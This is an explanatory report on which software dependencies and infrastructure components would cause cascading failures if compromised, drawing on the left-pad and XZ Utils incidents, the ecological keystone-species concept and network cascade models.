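# Finding the software and infrastructure components whose compromise by AI-enabled attackers would cascade

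## Software dependencies and the ways a component can fail

A software dependency is a piece of software that another piece needs in order to build or run. Nearly every program has some, because programmers usually reuse existing code for tasks such as reading a file or encrypting a message. An enormous amount of software relies on a fairly small number of these shared pieces, and on some of the accounts that publish them and the services that distribute them. When one of these fails, much of the software that relies on it can fail too. Defenders would like to know which ones these are, and so would attackers, some of whom now use AI systems to find flaws, write malicious code or run parts of an intrusion.

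### Packages, registries and maintainers

Developers usually share reusable code as packages, each with a name and a version number. A package registry is a public service that hosts packages, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and Maven Central for Java. npm is the largest of these. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (Mens and Decan) reports that it grew from 462,000 packages in April 2017 to nearly 4.9 million in October 2024. A maintainer is a person or account with the right to publish new versions of a package. *PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) notes that anyone who registers with PyPI and confirms an email address can publish packages there.

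Developers list the packages their project needs in a file called a manifest. These packages are the project's direct dependencies. Each has its own manifest naming further packages, and the installation program fetches those too, along with any packages they need in turn. Packages installed this way that are not on the developers' own list are transitive dependencies. In *What Is Under the Hood?*, a study of construction software, Tamanna and Uddin (2026) give the example of a tool that detects protective equipment. Its developers might declare a single image-processing package and receive several others that they never chose and may not know about.

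*How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) resolved everything installed by 50 popular projects from each of ten registries. The npm (JavaScript) projects declared 30.9 packages on average and pulled in another 52.8. The Maven (Java) projects declared 5.4 and pulled in 74.9, and a typical Java project in the study listed eight packages and ended up with 127. Python projects declared 4.2 and pulled in 6.1. A minority of extreme projects raises the Java average, and the npm average includes tools that only the package's own developers need, such as those for testing. Still, most of the packages that an average Java or JavaScript project in the sample installs are ones its developers did not list.

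### The dependency graph

A dependency graph represents each package as a point and each dependency as an arrow. The common convention, which Hafner, Mur and Bernard (2021) use in *Node package manager's dependency network robustness*, puts an arrow from A to B if A depends on B. Problems therefore spread against the direction of the arrows, from B to A and then to whatever depends on A.

Some researchers draw the arrows the other way, from each package to the ones that need it. *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability* (2026) does this in its map of 2,030 packages from Bioconductor, a collection of software for biology. Either direction works, but a reader who confuses the two will mistake the most exposed packages for the most important ones.

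Each arrow also has a version requirement. A fixed (or "pinned") requirement names one exact version. A floating requirement accepts a range, such as 1.4.2 up to but excluding 2.0.0, and the installer normally takes the newest release that fits. Two routes through the graph can impose different requirements on the same package. If one route needs version 1.5 or later and another needs 1.7 or later, the project needs 1.7 or later. Version requirements largely determine how fast a failure reaches the software that depends on a package, and whether a repair reaches it at all.

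A component can fail its dependents (the software that needs it) in four ways. Someone can remove it, it can contain an accidental flaw, its maintainer can gradually abandon it, or an attacker can take control of it.

### Removal: the left-pad incident

On 22 March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu withdrew all 273 of his packages from npm. He had just lost a dispute over the name of one of them, kik, which the registry decided to give to the messaging company Kik. Another was left-pad, which InfoQ's *NPM was Broken for 2.5 Hours* (2016) described as an eleven-line function for padding text on the left.

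Installations began to fail at a rate of hundreds per minute shortly after 2:30 p.m. Pacific time, according to the account published that week by npm, the company that ran the registry. Most of the affected projects had never listed left-pad as a dependency and had inherited it through another package, line-numbers. Babel, a widely used tool for translating newer JavaScript into older forms, also relied on line-numbers, and its developers hadn't chosen left-pad either.

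Within ten minutes, another developer, Cameron Westland, published a functionally identical left-pad under the same name. He had to call it version 1.0.0 because npm never allows anyone to reuse a version number. But line-numbers required exactly version 0.0.3, so many projects kept failing even though a substitute was available for almost all of the two-and-a-half-hour outage. npm's staff eventually restored the original 0.0.3 from a backup, which the rules did not normally allow, and finished at 4:55.

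Accounts differ on how much damage the removal did. Mens and Decan, writing eight years later, describe a breakdown of popular web applications including Facebook and Netflix. *A single Node of failure*, a report from the month of the removal, found widespread failure of automated builds (the process that assembles a program from its parts) but no major interruptions to live services. The earlier account fits better with how the removal worked, because removing a package from a registry stops anyone from fetching it but does not affect copies already running. A company would have noticed within minutes if it rebuilt its software many times a day, but might never have noticed if it rebuilt monthly.

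npm apologised and changed its rules within days. Under the new policy, authors could freely withdraw a version for its first 24 hours. After that they had to contact npm's support staff, who would refuse if the removal broke anyone else's installation. If an author emptied a package completely, npm would put a placeholder under its name so that nobody could seize it for malicious purposes. A revision in January 2020 let authors withdraw older packages by themselves on three conditions: no other package in the public registry depends on it, it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and it has a single owner. The current policy keeps those conditions. For a package in its first 72 hours, only the no-dependents condition applies. Everyone else can "deprecate" a package, which leaves it available and attaches a warning.

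These rules would prevent most of what happened in 2016, but they rely on the registry's data, which doesn't show which private software depends on a package. npm's 2016 announcement describes a hypothetical framework that no public package depends on but that a consultancy has used for years to develop private applications. The download threshold covers some such cases. Anyone measuring a component's importance from public data faces the same limitation.

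Removing vulnerable software from a registry can also break the packages that depend on it. Mahon and colleagues examined 378,573 PyPI packages and found 4,655 that accept only versions of a dependency with a known security flaw. If the registry withdrew those versions, the packages that need them would no longer install. The researchers checked for only 67 flaws, so the true number is probably much higher.

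### Flaws and neglect

An accidental flaw is a mistake in the code that an attacker could exploit. It reaches dependents when they install the component, but it does no immediate harm and the software still works. The flaw remains until someone finds and fixes it and the dependents install the fix.

Flaws in software dependencies can take years to be fixed and publicly reported. Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, sampled about 1.08 million npm packages and found that 21.6% had at least one known flaw somewhere among their dependencies. Only 61.3% of the packages had any dependencies, so more than a third of the packages with dependencies were affected. The median time from the first release containing a flaw was 59 months to a fix and 71 months to a public notice. The fix came before the notice in 83% of cases, which is partly reassuring, but a fix helps only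 the people who install it.

Many projects that must act to receive a security patch don't install it. Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues, in *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, followed 3,857 active projects in this position. By the end of the study 44% had installed the patch, after 8.5 months on average. That count excludes projects whose floating requirements fetched the patch automatically, so the ecosystem as a whole does better. A known flaw in a direct or indirect dependency also does not always make an application vulnerable because, as Tamanna and Uddin point out, the application may never use the faulty part.

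Abandonment is an even slower way for a component to fail. Miller and colleagues studied 28,100 npm packages that had reached at least 10,000 downloads in some month, and found that 15% were abandoned between 2015 and 2020. They counted a package as abandoned only if its developers announced it or if two years of regular activity were followed by two years of complete silence. Of the active projects that depended directly on an abandoned package, 18% removed it, taking 13.5 months on average. Projects that got an explicit notice of abandonment were 1.58 times as likely to react at any given time.

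So few bothered probably because an abandoned package still works just as well after its maintainer leaves. The harm comes later, through the other kinds of failure, when nobody is left to fix the next flaw or a stranger volunteers to take over. Mens and Decan recount that in November 2018 the npm package event-stream passed to a new developer, who turned out to be malicious and added code to steal cryptocurrency. In the XZ Utils case, which came to light in March 2024, an attacker spent two years winning the trust of a maintainer who could no longer keep up with the Linux compression package, then took over its maintenance and inserted a backdoor.

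### Compromise

Both of those stories end in a compromise, meaning that an attacker gains control over what a component does. The compromised version reaches dependents as an ordinary update, and every project whose requirement allows newer versions can receive it at its next installation. It can therefore spread quickly, as security patches do.

Pinning every dependency to an exact version, the obvious defence, works less well than one would expect. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) replayed npm's version choices at past points in time. Projects that pinned their direct dependencies kept more outdated and vulnerable code, as expected. In larger dependency graphs, they were also more exposed to malicious updates because of how npm resolves versions. A single project therefore can't fully protect itself through its own manifest, and much depends on what the maintainers further down the graph do.

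A compromised component is worse than a missing one. When a component goes missing, builds stop and people complain, and the loss is roughly whatever the component did, which in left-pad's case was adding spaces to text. A compromised component keeps working, so nobody has a reason to inspect it. Its code also runs with the permissions of the software that includes it, so the possible harm does not depend on the component's size or purpose. One reader who commented under *A single Node of failure* wondered what would have happened, and whether anyone would have noticed, if left-pad had kept padding text while saving a copy of anything that looked like a password. An attacker who controls a component can also disable it, causing the same harm as its removal.

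Restoring a good copy of a package, which ended the 2016 left-pad incident, does not recover passwords or publishing credentials stolen through a compromised version. With those, an attacker can publish bad versions of other packages that have no dependency link to the first. In August 2026 a single compromised account on the code-hosting site GitHub spread credential-stealing malware across hundreds of packages, as Underhill (2026) reported in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*. The next day Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, described a worm, a program that spreads by itself, in more than 400 npm packages. The two billion installs are those packages' normal traffic, and far fewer machines may have received a bad version.

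Existing packages matter so much because they already have users. Researchers at the data company Databricks examined about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Most were malicious from the start, but the 7% that were legitimate until attackers took them over accounted for more than 99% of the recorded download exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*.

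### Which components matter

In the seven registries that Mens and Decan review, fewer than 30% of packages had any other package depending on them, and fewer than 17% of those packages were the target of over 80% of all dependencies. Hafner and colleagues simulated failures in the connected part of npm as it stood in 2021, assuming that a failed package takes down everything that depends on it. The failure of one well-chosen package affected 29.7% of that network.

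Left-pad shows that such packages can be hard to spot. Before 22 March 2016 it was eleven lines of trivial code, one of 273 packages by the same author. It was important only because Babel relied on a package that relied on it. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) argues for this reason that a project's importance has to be judged from the whole network, not just from its own popularity. Ecologists face a similar problem with keystone species, organisms whose effect on their surroundings is far larger than their abundance would suggest. They have spent decades arguing about how to identify one without first removing it. For software, the problem is to identify the few components whose importance is far out of proportion to their size before one of them fails.

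## The keystone species idea and what carries over to software

The word "keystone" entered ecology through an experiment on a rocky shore in Washington State. In June 1963 the zoologist Robert Paine began prying purple starfish off a stretch of rock about eight metres long and two metres from top to bottom at Mukkaw Bay, and kept it clear of them from then on. He left the neighbouring stretch alone for comparison. The starfish was the top predator on that shore and ate mussels, barnacles and other shellfish.

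Most of the animals there compete for room on the rock. *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity* (Paine, 1966) reports that barnacles had taken over 60 to 80% of the space by September. By the following June, small, fast-growing mussels were crowding out the barnacles, most of the algae were disappearing for lack of space, and the larger grazing animals had left. The number of species fell from 15 to eight, while the neighbouring stretch looked the same as before.

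Removing the starfish also harmed species it didn't eat. A sponge and the sea slug that fed on it were displaced, and anemones became sparser, because they had been living in gaps that the starfish kept open by eating other species. Predatory snails became 10 to 20 times as dense, but this had no apparent effect on the number of species. A snail eats one barnacle at a time and leaves the shell in place, whereas a starfish can clear 20 to 60 at once.

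Most retellings give the time as three years, which is slightly too long for a paper published at the start of 1966. Some are less accurate still, such as HHMI's *Purple Sea Star*, which gives a drop from 16 species to eight in a single year. In 1966 Paine could only predict that mussels would come to dominate the stretch. They did, and after ten years the shore was nearly a mussel monoculture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Ecologists Struggle to Get a Grip on ‘Keystone Species’*.

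When Paine described his results to the paleoecologist Estella Leopold, she suggested giving the idea a more evocative label. In a short 1969 note, he called the starfish a keystone species, after the wedge-shaped stone at the top of an arch. He added that such species "may be unimportant as energy transformers", meaning that little of the community's food energy may pass through them. Discover Wildlife's *What is a a keystone species?* quotes Paine as saying the term was supposed to convey "nature's dynamic fragility and the unsuspected consequences" of removing a species.

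The second example in the 1969 note has not held up well. Paine suggested that large sea snails called tritons protected the Great Barrier Reef by eating a coral-eating starfish, and that souvenir collectors had caused a plague of the starfish by taking the snails. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker, in *The keystone species concept*, point out that a triton eats only about one of these starfish a week, and that outbreaks recurred in 1979, 1994 and 2003 even though the snails had been protected since 1969. At Mukkaw Bay, Paine had removed the starfish there himself, but he had only a plausible explanation of the tritons' role.

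### Measuring community importance

Ecologists used the term "keystone species" for 25 years without agreeing on what it meant. Participants at a small conference in Hilo, Hawaii, tried to settle the definition in December 1994. *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones* (Power, Tilman and colleagues, 1996), which Paine co-wrote, then proposed a way to measure keystone status. It defines a keystone as a species whose effect is "large, and disproportionately large relative to its abundance".

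They called their measure community importance. Strictly, it is the rate at which some trait of the community changes as the species becomes more or less abundant. The effect of a slight change in abundance is hard to detect, so in practice ecologists usually try to remove the species entirely and calculate

CI = [(tN − tD) / tN] × (1 / p)

where

- CI is the community importance of the species;
- tN is the value of the chosen trait, such as the number of species, in the intact community;
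- tD is the value of the same trait after someone has removed the species;
- p is the species' share of the community's abundance before the removal, usually its weight as a proportion of the combined weight of all the other species.

The part in square brackets is the proportion of the trait lost when the species is removed, and dividing by p compares that loss with the species' abundance. If removing a species with 5% of the biomass lowers the trait by 5%, its CI is 1. If removing it raises the trait by 5% instead, its CI is −1. A keystone has a CI far above 1 or far below −1.

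In the starfish experiment, tN is 15 and tD is 8, so removing the starfish cut the number of species by 7/15, or 47%. If starfish made up 2% of the biomass (a figure chosen only for illustration), their community importance would be 0.47 / 0.02, or about 23. At 10% it would be 4.7, and at 0.5% it would be 93. Starfish would have to make up 47% of the biomass to score 1, so they qualify as a keystone species on any reasonable guess of p. But the score depends mostly on p, which is the number ecologists have the most trouble measuring.

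The result also depends on which trait is measured. Paine counted only the species that occupy the rock, and he noted that he had no data on the smaller creatures living among the mussels. Lafferty and Suchanek (2016), in *Revisiting Paine’s 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment*, supplied those data from samples that Suchanek had taken in the 1970s, mostly at nearby Tatoosh Island. With starfish, the shore has about 45 species, including those that grow on other organisms. Without starfish, it has only about eight on the rock but more than 300 in the thick mussel beds that take over. Using 45 and 300 in the formula, with the same assumed 2%, gives about −280. The starfish now looks even more important, but it lowers diversity instead of raising it. Neither figure is a mistake, since they count different sets of species.

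### Keystones, dominant species and the merely rare

Power and colleagues drew a chart to show where keystones fall. The horizontal axis is a species' share of the biomass, and the vertical axis is its total effect (the part of the formula in square brackets, ignoring the sign). A species whose effect is proportional to its abundance lies on the diagonal.

Trees, giant kelp, prairie grass and reef-building corals lie near the diagonal at the top right because they have enormous effects and enormous biomass. Ecologists call these dominant species. The starfish, the sea otter and freshwater bass are keystone species, which lie at the top left because they have large effects and little biomass.

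Most rare species have little effect and sit at the bottom left of the chart, but some of them would still have a very high CI. Power and colleagues imagine a virus that makes wildebeest sneeze. Its effect might be many times greater than its tiny weight would predict and still be too small to matter. A distemper virus that killed lions could weigh as little and qualify as a keystone. A keystone therefore needs both a CI far from zero and a total effect large enough to shape a natural system and be detectable amid its noise.

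They gave no numerical threshold for either condition. They had no measurements for placing any species on the chart, and called the positions "educated guesses".

### The objections

*The diversity of animals identified as keystone species* (Shukla, Gaynor and colleagues, 2023) lists 230 animals that researchers had described as keystones in 157 studies, from sharks and wolves to honeybees, the cabbage butterfly and the ice rat. Bruce Menge, an ecologist who trained under Paine, told Quanta Magazine that the paper only summarised how people had used and misused the term. The paper did not test whether any of the 230 fitted the definition.

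Mills, Soule and Doak (1993), in *The Keystone-Species Concept in Ecology and Conservation*, found the word "keystone" applied to predators, prey, plants, pollinators and dam-builders. Removing the species would lower diversity in some cases and raise it in others. They wanted ecologists to drop the label and measure how strongly species affect one another instead. They were also wary of the assumption that a few species matter greatly and the rest hardly at all. The one study they could find on this had measured seven grazing animals and found two with strong effects on kelp, which could mean that strong effects are unusual or that 29% of species have them.

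The Hilo definition of 1994 and the community importance formula of 1996 answered part of this, but Cottee-Jones and Whittaker still objected. They argued that nearly every species makes up a tiny share of its community's biomass, so dividing by that share turns most species, and almost every top predator, into keystones. Dividing by a very small number also magnifies any error in measuring it. Requiring a large total effect is a good reply to the first objection, and it excludes the wildebeest virus, but the requirement is of little use until somebody sets the threshold, and nobody had. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker proposed dropping proportion and calling a keystone any species "of demonstrable importance for ecosystem function". That would be easier to apply, but it would include trees and corals, and so lose the point that something small can matter a great deal.

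They also thought the original evidence was thin. Paine removed one species from one eight-metre stretch and did not repeat the experiment elsewhere until after he had published. Macmillan's *Predators can have dramatic effects on communities*, a textbook chapter, describes a similar fall in the number of species after starfish removals in New Zealand, on shores that share no species with those of the Pacific Northwest.

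A harder problem is that a species may be a keystone in only some of the places it lives. On the Oregon coast, Menge and his colleagues found that the purple starfish controlled the shore on headlands exposed to the waves. In sheltered spots, sometimes only tens of metres away, it had little or no effect. Few young mussels settled there, and at one site shifting sand killed the mussels before starfish could. A former student told Quanta Magazine that Paine called the animal "just another sea star" in Alaska, where its favourite mussel doesn't live.

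Ecologists also can't recognise a keystone by looking at it. Power and colleagues cite a survey of well-studied marine and freshwater cases, which checked whether predators in keystone systems prefer to eat the dominant prey and examined eleven other traits of predators, prey and habitats. None of these reliably separated the systems with keystones from those without. They were pessimistic about ever writing a field guide to such species. They recommended studying which features of a setting make a species critical there, and they had some leads. For example, fruit-eating bats on South Pacific islands appear to be keystones where people have exterminated the large fruit-eating birds, because nothing else is left to spread the seeds, but probably aren't where the birds survive.

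The last objection is that some communities may have no keystones because several species can do each job. The biologist Yang-Yu Liu and his colleagues trained a deep learning model on samples from human guts and mouths, soil and coral, then had it predict what would happen to each community if one microbe vanished. Their score for "keystone-ness" ran from 0 to 1, and the highest value they found was about 0.2, Liu told Quanta Magazine. He thinks microbial communities have a lot of functional redundancy, meaning that many species could stand in for one another. Laboratory results mostly fit this view. *Structured interactions explain the absence of keystone species in synthetic microcosms*, a study that removed species one at a time from assembled communities, generally found no keystones, and only one removal significantly changed the abundance of three other species. Another group's experiment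 found one microbe whose absence let five others invade.

In response to his own finding, Liu argued that a microbe with a low average score can still matter a great deal to one person, because everybody's mix of microbes is different.

### What carries over to software

Three parts of the keystone idea fit software well. The most obvious is disproportion. Left-pad was eleven lines long, and its removal broke builds across the JavaScript world. The registries also have the lopsided pattern that Mills and colleagues said the keystone idea assumes, in which most dependencies point to a small minority of packages, though a package's dependency count does not by itself measure its effect.

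The effects also travel indirectly, reaching Babel through line-numbers much as they reached the sponge and the anemones through the mussels. *Deciphering microbial interactions and detecting keystone species with co-occurrence networks* also found indirect effects in simulated microbial communities. As a species became more of a keystone, it did not interact directly with more species, but the number it affected through others rose steadily. Counting only direct dependents is therefore likely to miss some of the packages that matter.

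A program, though, needs its packages in order to run, whereas the sponge needed the starfish only to keep the mussels down. A closer match for a software library would be the fig trees, palm nuts and nectar that feed the animals of some tropical forests through lean seasons. Mills and colleagues report one ecologist's prediction that losing them would reduce the forest's bird and mammal biomass by half to three-quarters. The mussel bed is another match, since hundreds of species live in it, but mussels are a dominant species and not a keystone. The closest software equivalent of Paine's starfish might be something that holds other things in check, such as a registry's screening for malicious uploads. Hardly any packages list such a service as a dependency, so a dependency graph would not show how important it is.

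Importance in software also depends on the setting. A missing package may only inconvenience a project that accepts a range of versions, but it can halt one that requires a version nobody can fetch. As with the fruit bats, a package can become critical without any change to its own code if its alternatives stop being maintained. Any assessment therefore has to include substitutability (how easily dependents can switch).

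This should make people careful about adopting someone else's list of critical components. *Biotic and Environmental Drivers of Plant Microbiomes Across a Permafrost Thaw Gradient* used PageRank, a score computed from a network's links, to identify the top 1% of microbes in each of 27 networks. It found 75 candidate keystones, none of which was in the top 1% in every network. *Activity‐Informed Network Analysis Reveals Keystone Microbes Shaping Freshwater Ecosystem Function* kept a candidate microbe and repeatedly drew new neighbours for it at random. One candidate met the study's standard for staying well connected in 42% of the trials, and another in 11%. In software, a package that is critical to npm as a whole may be irrelevant to a particular hospital, which may depend on something that would not be in the top thousand of any public ranking.

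Someone also has to choose which trait to measure, and the 45 and 300 species on the Washington shore show how much the result depends on that choice. For software, the trait could be the share of builds that still succeed, the number of machines that run an attacker's code, or the hours a service is down. A component can rank at the top on one of these measures and very low on another.

### What would count as abundance

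The keystone idea measures a species' impact relative to its biomass, and software has no obvious equivalent of biomass. Code size is the easiest substitute to measure. It captures what surprised people about left-pad, but it is open to Cottee-Jones and Whittaker's objection, because registries are full of tiny packages and dividing by lines of code would give a high score to any with a few users. A package's size also has little to do with the harm an attacker could do by taking it over.

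Visibility is closer to what Paine meant by unsuspected consequences. Using it would mean comparing how much a component matters with how many people have heard of it. Downloads are the usual stand-in for visibility, but installers automatically fetch packages that other packages need. A package with many dependents therefore gets many downloads even if few people know its name, so dividing importance by downloads would cancel out part of the effect being measured. Popularity and structural importance can also diverge. Asking developers which components they have heard of would be a better measure but would cost far more.

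Funding, or the hours that maintainers put in, is probably the most useful candidate for deciding what to protect, because it compares what would be lost with the money or work that goes into preventing the loss. In the XZ Utils case, the attacker exploited a maintainer who could no longer keep up. But much maintenance work is unpaid and unrecorded, and dividing by funding would give an unfunded package an infinite score.

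These choices can rank packages in opposite orders. Suppose removing either of two packages would stop a tenth of all builds. One has 100 lines of code and 50 million downloads a week, and the other has 100,000 lines and 5 million downloads. Dividing by lines of code gives the first package a score a thousand times higher, while dividing by downloads gives the second a score ten times higher. Nothing in ecology settles which is right, and ecologists disagree on whether to count individuals or weigh them.

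When deciding what to protect, it may be best to use the total effect without the division, because the total effect determines how much there is to lose. A famous, well-funded, enormous component with a large total effect deserves as much protection as an obscure one with the same effect. Small size, obscurity and poor funding are still useful to know about, as possible signs that nobody is looking after the component yet.

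### Removal experiments and deliberate attacks

Nobody can run Paine's experiment on a public registry, because removing a package to see what breaks would cause the damage the exercise is meant to prevent. npm adopted rules after left-pad to stop people doing this. Even ecologists can manage only a few removals, since testing every combination of species in a community of 15 would take more than 32,000 treatments. The effects can also be slow to appear. When researchers excluded kangaroo rats and their relatives from desert plots, the strong effects took more than ten years to show, and by then the researchers' funding had ended.

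Ecologists have two ways around this, and both have equivalents in software. One is to study removals that have already happened. Much of what they know about sea otters comes from overhunting, after which sea urchins multiplied and ate the kelp. Incidents like left-pad provide the same kind of evidence for software, but there are few of them and nobody chose them to be representative.

The other way is to simulate the removal on a computer. *Networks as tools for defining emergent properties of microbiomes and their stability* describes how researchers do this for microbes, which are hard to remove selectively from a living community. They build a network of which microbes occur together, then delete well-connected candidates from it. This shows how the deletion affects the network, but how well the result applies to the living community depends on how accurate the links are. Hafner and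 colleagues' simulation of npm is the same kind of exercise.

Links are easier to map in software than in microbial ecology because package manifests list dependencies, while ecologists often have to infer the links between microbes from which ones turn up together. A company can also run a small removal experiment by blocking a package in a test copy of its systems and seeing what stops working. The results will reveal a lot about the company's own systems but very little about the rest of the registry.

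Neither method deals with the biggest difference between a shoreline and a package registry, which is that people attack software deliberately. Lafferty and Suchanek recount how a disease began killing purple starfish from southern Alaska to Baja California in 2013. The die-off resembled Paine's experiment on a vast scale, but the disease did not strike starfish because of what their absence would do to the shore. An attacker who knows which component matters most can target it, so averages over random failures are a poor guide to the damage an attacker could do.

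An attacker can also take control of a component without removing it. The community importance formula compares the intact community with the same community after the species is removed, so it doesn't cover compromised components that stay in place. A ranking based on real or simulated removals would therefore put an easily replaced package near the bottom, however much harm it could do under an attacker's control.

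Attackers also adapt, so if defenders secure the most critical components, the next most critical become the better targets. A published ranking is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Attackers can compromise many components at once. Mills and colleagues warned that removing several ordinary species together could do as much damage as removing one keystone. The worm that Muncaster described in August 2026 was in more than 400 packages.

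## How one failure spreads: models of cascades and their limits

A cascade is a failure that spreads as each failed component causes others to fail. Much of what researchers know about cascades comes from simple mathematical models that represent components as points (nodes) and the connections between them as lines (links). Four of these models have shaped how people think about fragile infrastructure. Each defines failure differently, so a node that is critical in one model can be unimportant in another. A result about critical nodes therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which definition of failure it uses.

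### Lost connections

The best known of the four, *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000), compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One had its links placed at random, so most nodes had about four. The other grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produces a few heavily connected hubs and leaves the large majority of nodes with very few links, a pattern physicists call scale-free.

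In this model, a node fails when the experimenter deletes it and its links. Albert and colleagues measured the damage by the average number of steps between any two remaining nodes. In the scale-free network, deleting a random 5% of the nodes left this average unchanged, because a random pick is almost always a poorly connected node. Deleting the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the random network, how they chose the nodes made little difference because there were no hubs.

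The scale-free network broke into small fragments after losing the best-connected 18% or so of its nodes, while the random network lasted until about 28%. A map of the Internet from the time, with 6,209 nodes, fell apart after losing its best-connected 3% or so, although random losses of up to 2.5% of nodes did not change the distance between the rest.

The result became famous well outside physics. *Network Robustness Revisited* (2022) says the paper that reported it had been cited nearly 10,000 times, and that several caveats known to experts have received much less attention.

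The most important caveat for software is that failures don't spread in this model. Only the nodes the experimenter deletes fail, and a node that has lost half its neighbours keeps working as before. The model measures how well a network stays connected as nodes are removed. Modelling a cascade also requires a rule for how one failure causes another.

### Overload

Motter and Lai supplied such a rule in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002). They pointed out that many networks looked sturdy when judged only by whether they stayed connected. The web, for example, could remain well connected even after losing every page with five or more links. But power grids carry electricity and the Internet carries data, and when a node is lost, its load has to take another route.

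In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route between them. A node's load is the number of these routes that pass through it, and its capacity is

C = (1 + α) × L

where

- C is the most traffic the node can carry;
- L is its load when the whole network is working;
- α is the tolerance, or spare capacity, so α = 0.2 means 20% more than normal.

A node fails when its load exceeds its capacity. Suppose a node normally carries 100 routes and α is 0.2, so it can carry 120. If a failure elsewhere diverts another 30 routes through it, it fails too. All 130 routes must then take other paths, which may overload other nodes.

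Motter and Lai removed a single node from scale-free networks of about 5,000 nodes. Removing a random node rarely had much effect, but with 20% spare capacity, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even when nodes could carry twice their normal load, the largest connected part of the network shrank by more than 20%. Networks in which every node had exactly three links suffered no cascades, even with 5% spare capacity. Motter and Lai concluded that large cascades need both a very uneven spread of loads and the loss of one of the most loaded nodes.

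The outcome also depends on whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) describes power-grid models that disconnect overloaded lines one at a time and recalculate the flows after each. These models produce blackouts of every size, with small ones common and large ones rare, roughly as in records of real blackouts. Models that disconnect all the overloaded lines at once tend to produce either a small blackout or a huge one. This seemingly minor modelling choice can therefore determine how likely a catastrophe appears to be.

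### Thresholds, strict dependence and substitutes

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), the sociologist Duncan Watts tried to explain why nearly identical small shocks sometimes die out and sometimes spread to almost everything, in fads as well as power failures. Each node in his model has a threshold between 0 and 1 and switches state once at least that fraction of its neighbours have switched. Switching can mean adopting a fashion or, for a machine, failing.

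A node with a threshold of 0.18 and five neighbours will fail after one of them fails, since one in five is 20%. With six neighbours it can survive one failure, because one in six is only 17%. Watts calls nodes that a single failed neighbour can topple "vulnerable" and the rest "stable". A small shock can grow into a very large cascade only if vulnerable nodes connect to one another in a cluster that extends through the network. In a large random network that happens when

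Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z

where

- k is a number of neighbours, and the sum runs over all its possible values;
- pₖ is the share of nodes that have k neighbours;
- ρₖ is the chance that a node with k neighbours is vulnerable;
- z is the average number of neighbours.

Dividing both sides of the condition by z turns the left side into the average number of further nodes that a failure can reach through each neighbour it arrives at, counting only vulnerable neighbours. If this average is above one, failures can keep multiplying.

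More links therefore give a failure more places to spread, but they also make each node less likely to fail when one neighbour does, because that neighbour is a smaller share of the total. Large cascades happen only in networks that are neither very sparse nor very dense. Close to the dense end of that range, they are rare but enormous. In 1,000 trials on networks with an average of just over six neighbours, only one shock set off a large cascade, and it covered the entire network. Nothing about that shock distinguished it from the other 999. A long record of minor failures is therefore poor evidence that such a system is safe. Near the dense end, highly connected nodes were also not especially likely to start cascades, although they were in sparser networks.

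The threshold idea gives a precise way to say how badly one component needs another. *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability* applies a similar rule to networks in which the arrows run one way, from an input to whatever needs it. A node with d inputs fails when the number of missing inputs reaches τ × d, rounded up, and always at least one. The tolerance τ runs from 0 to 1. Take a component with four inputs:

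- at τ = 0 it fails as soon as any input is missing, which is strict dependence;
- at τ = 0.5 it fails when two are missing;
- at τ = 1 it fails only when all four are missing, which is the most tolerant kind of dependence.

Raising the tolerance τ from 0 to 0.5 cut the average damage from breaking one link to 6–9% of its original level in three families of artificial networks. The drop can be abrupt. In a network whose links came from a map of river channels, losses at exactly τ = 0.5 were still 97% of their level at τ = 0, but just above 0.5 they fell to 0.09% of that level. This is probably because many channels have two tributaries, so losing one is enough to cause failure at τ = 0.5, while at 0.51 both must be lost.

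Tolerance in the threshold rule is different from substitutability, the ease of switching to another component, because the rule applies only when inputs are interchangeable. It fits a town with four power lines, but not a program that uses one package to handle dates and another to encrypt messages, because the encryption package cannot handle dates. A program usually fails if any one of its different needs goes unmet, and any tolerance comes from having several possible suppliers for the same need.

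A substitute also has to be independent of the thing it replaces. If every route from the sources of a network to some outcome runs through one link, breaking that link destroys the outcome, whatever the tolerance. Similarly, two rival packages that both rely on a third don't protect against losing the third. A substitute also has to be usable in time, unlike left-pad's replacement, which came quickly but under the wrong version number.

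### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need communication networks to control them, and the computers in those networks need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this mutual dependence with two networks, A and B. Each node in A has one partner in B, and neither works without the other. To work, a node must also belong to the main connected cluster of its own network.

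Suppose some nodes in A fail at random. Their partners in B fail as well, and B breaks into pieces. Everything outside B's main cluster stops working, which takes out more nodes in A, and so on back and forth until the damage stops growing or nothing is left. When links are random and both networks have the same average number of links per node, their equations reduce to

S = p (1 − e^(−kS))²

where

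- S is the share of nodes still working at the end;
- p is the share that survived the initial damage;
- k is the average number of links per node within each network.

The bracketed term is the chance that a node has at least one link to the surviving cluster in one network. The node needs such a link in both networks, so the term is squared. The equation for a single network is the same without the square.

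That square makes the pair collapse abruptly. With no initial damage, a single random network has a large connected cluster as long as k is above 1, and the cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing as k falls towards 1. The pair needs k above about 2.46, and the share of nodes still working drops from 51% to zero as k falls past that value. (The paper's abstract prints 2.445, but its derivation gives 2.4554.) With four links per node, a single network keeps a large working cluster until it has lost 75% of its nodes at random, while the pair collapses after losing about 39%.

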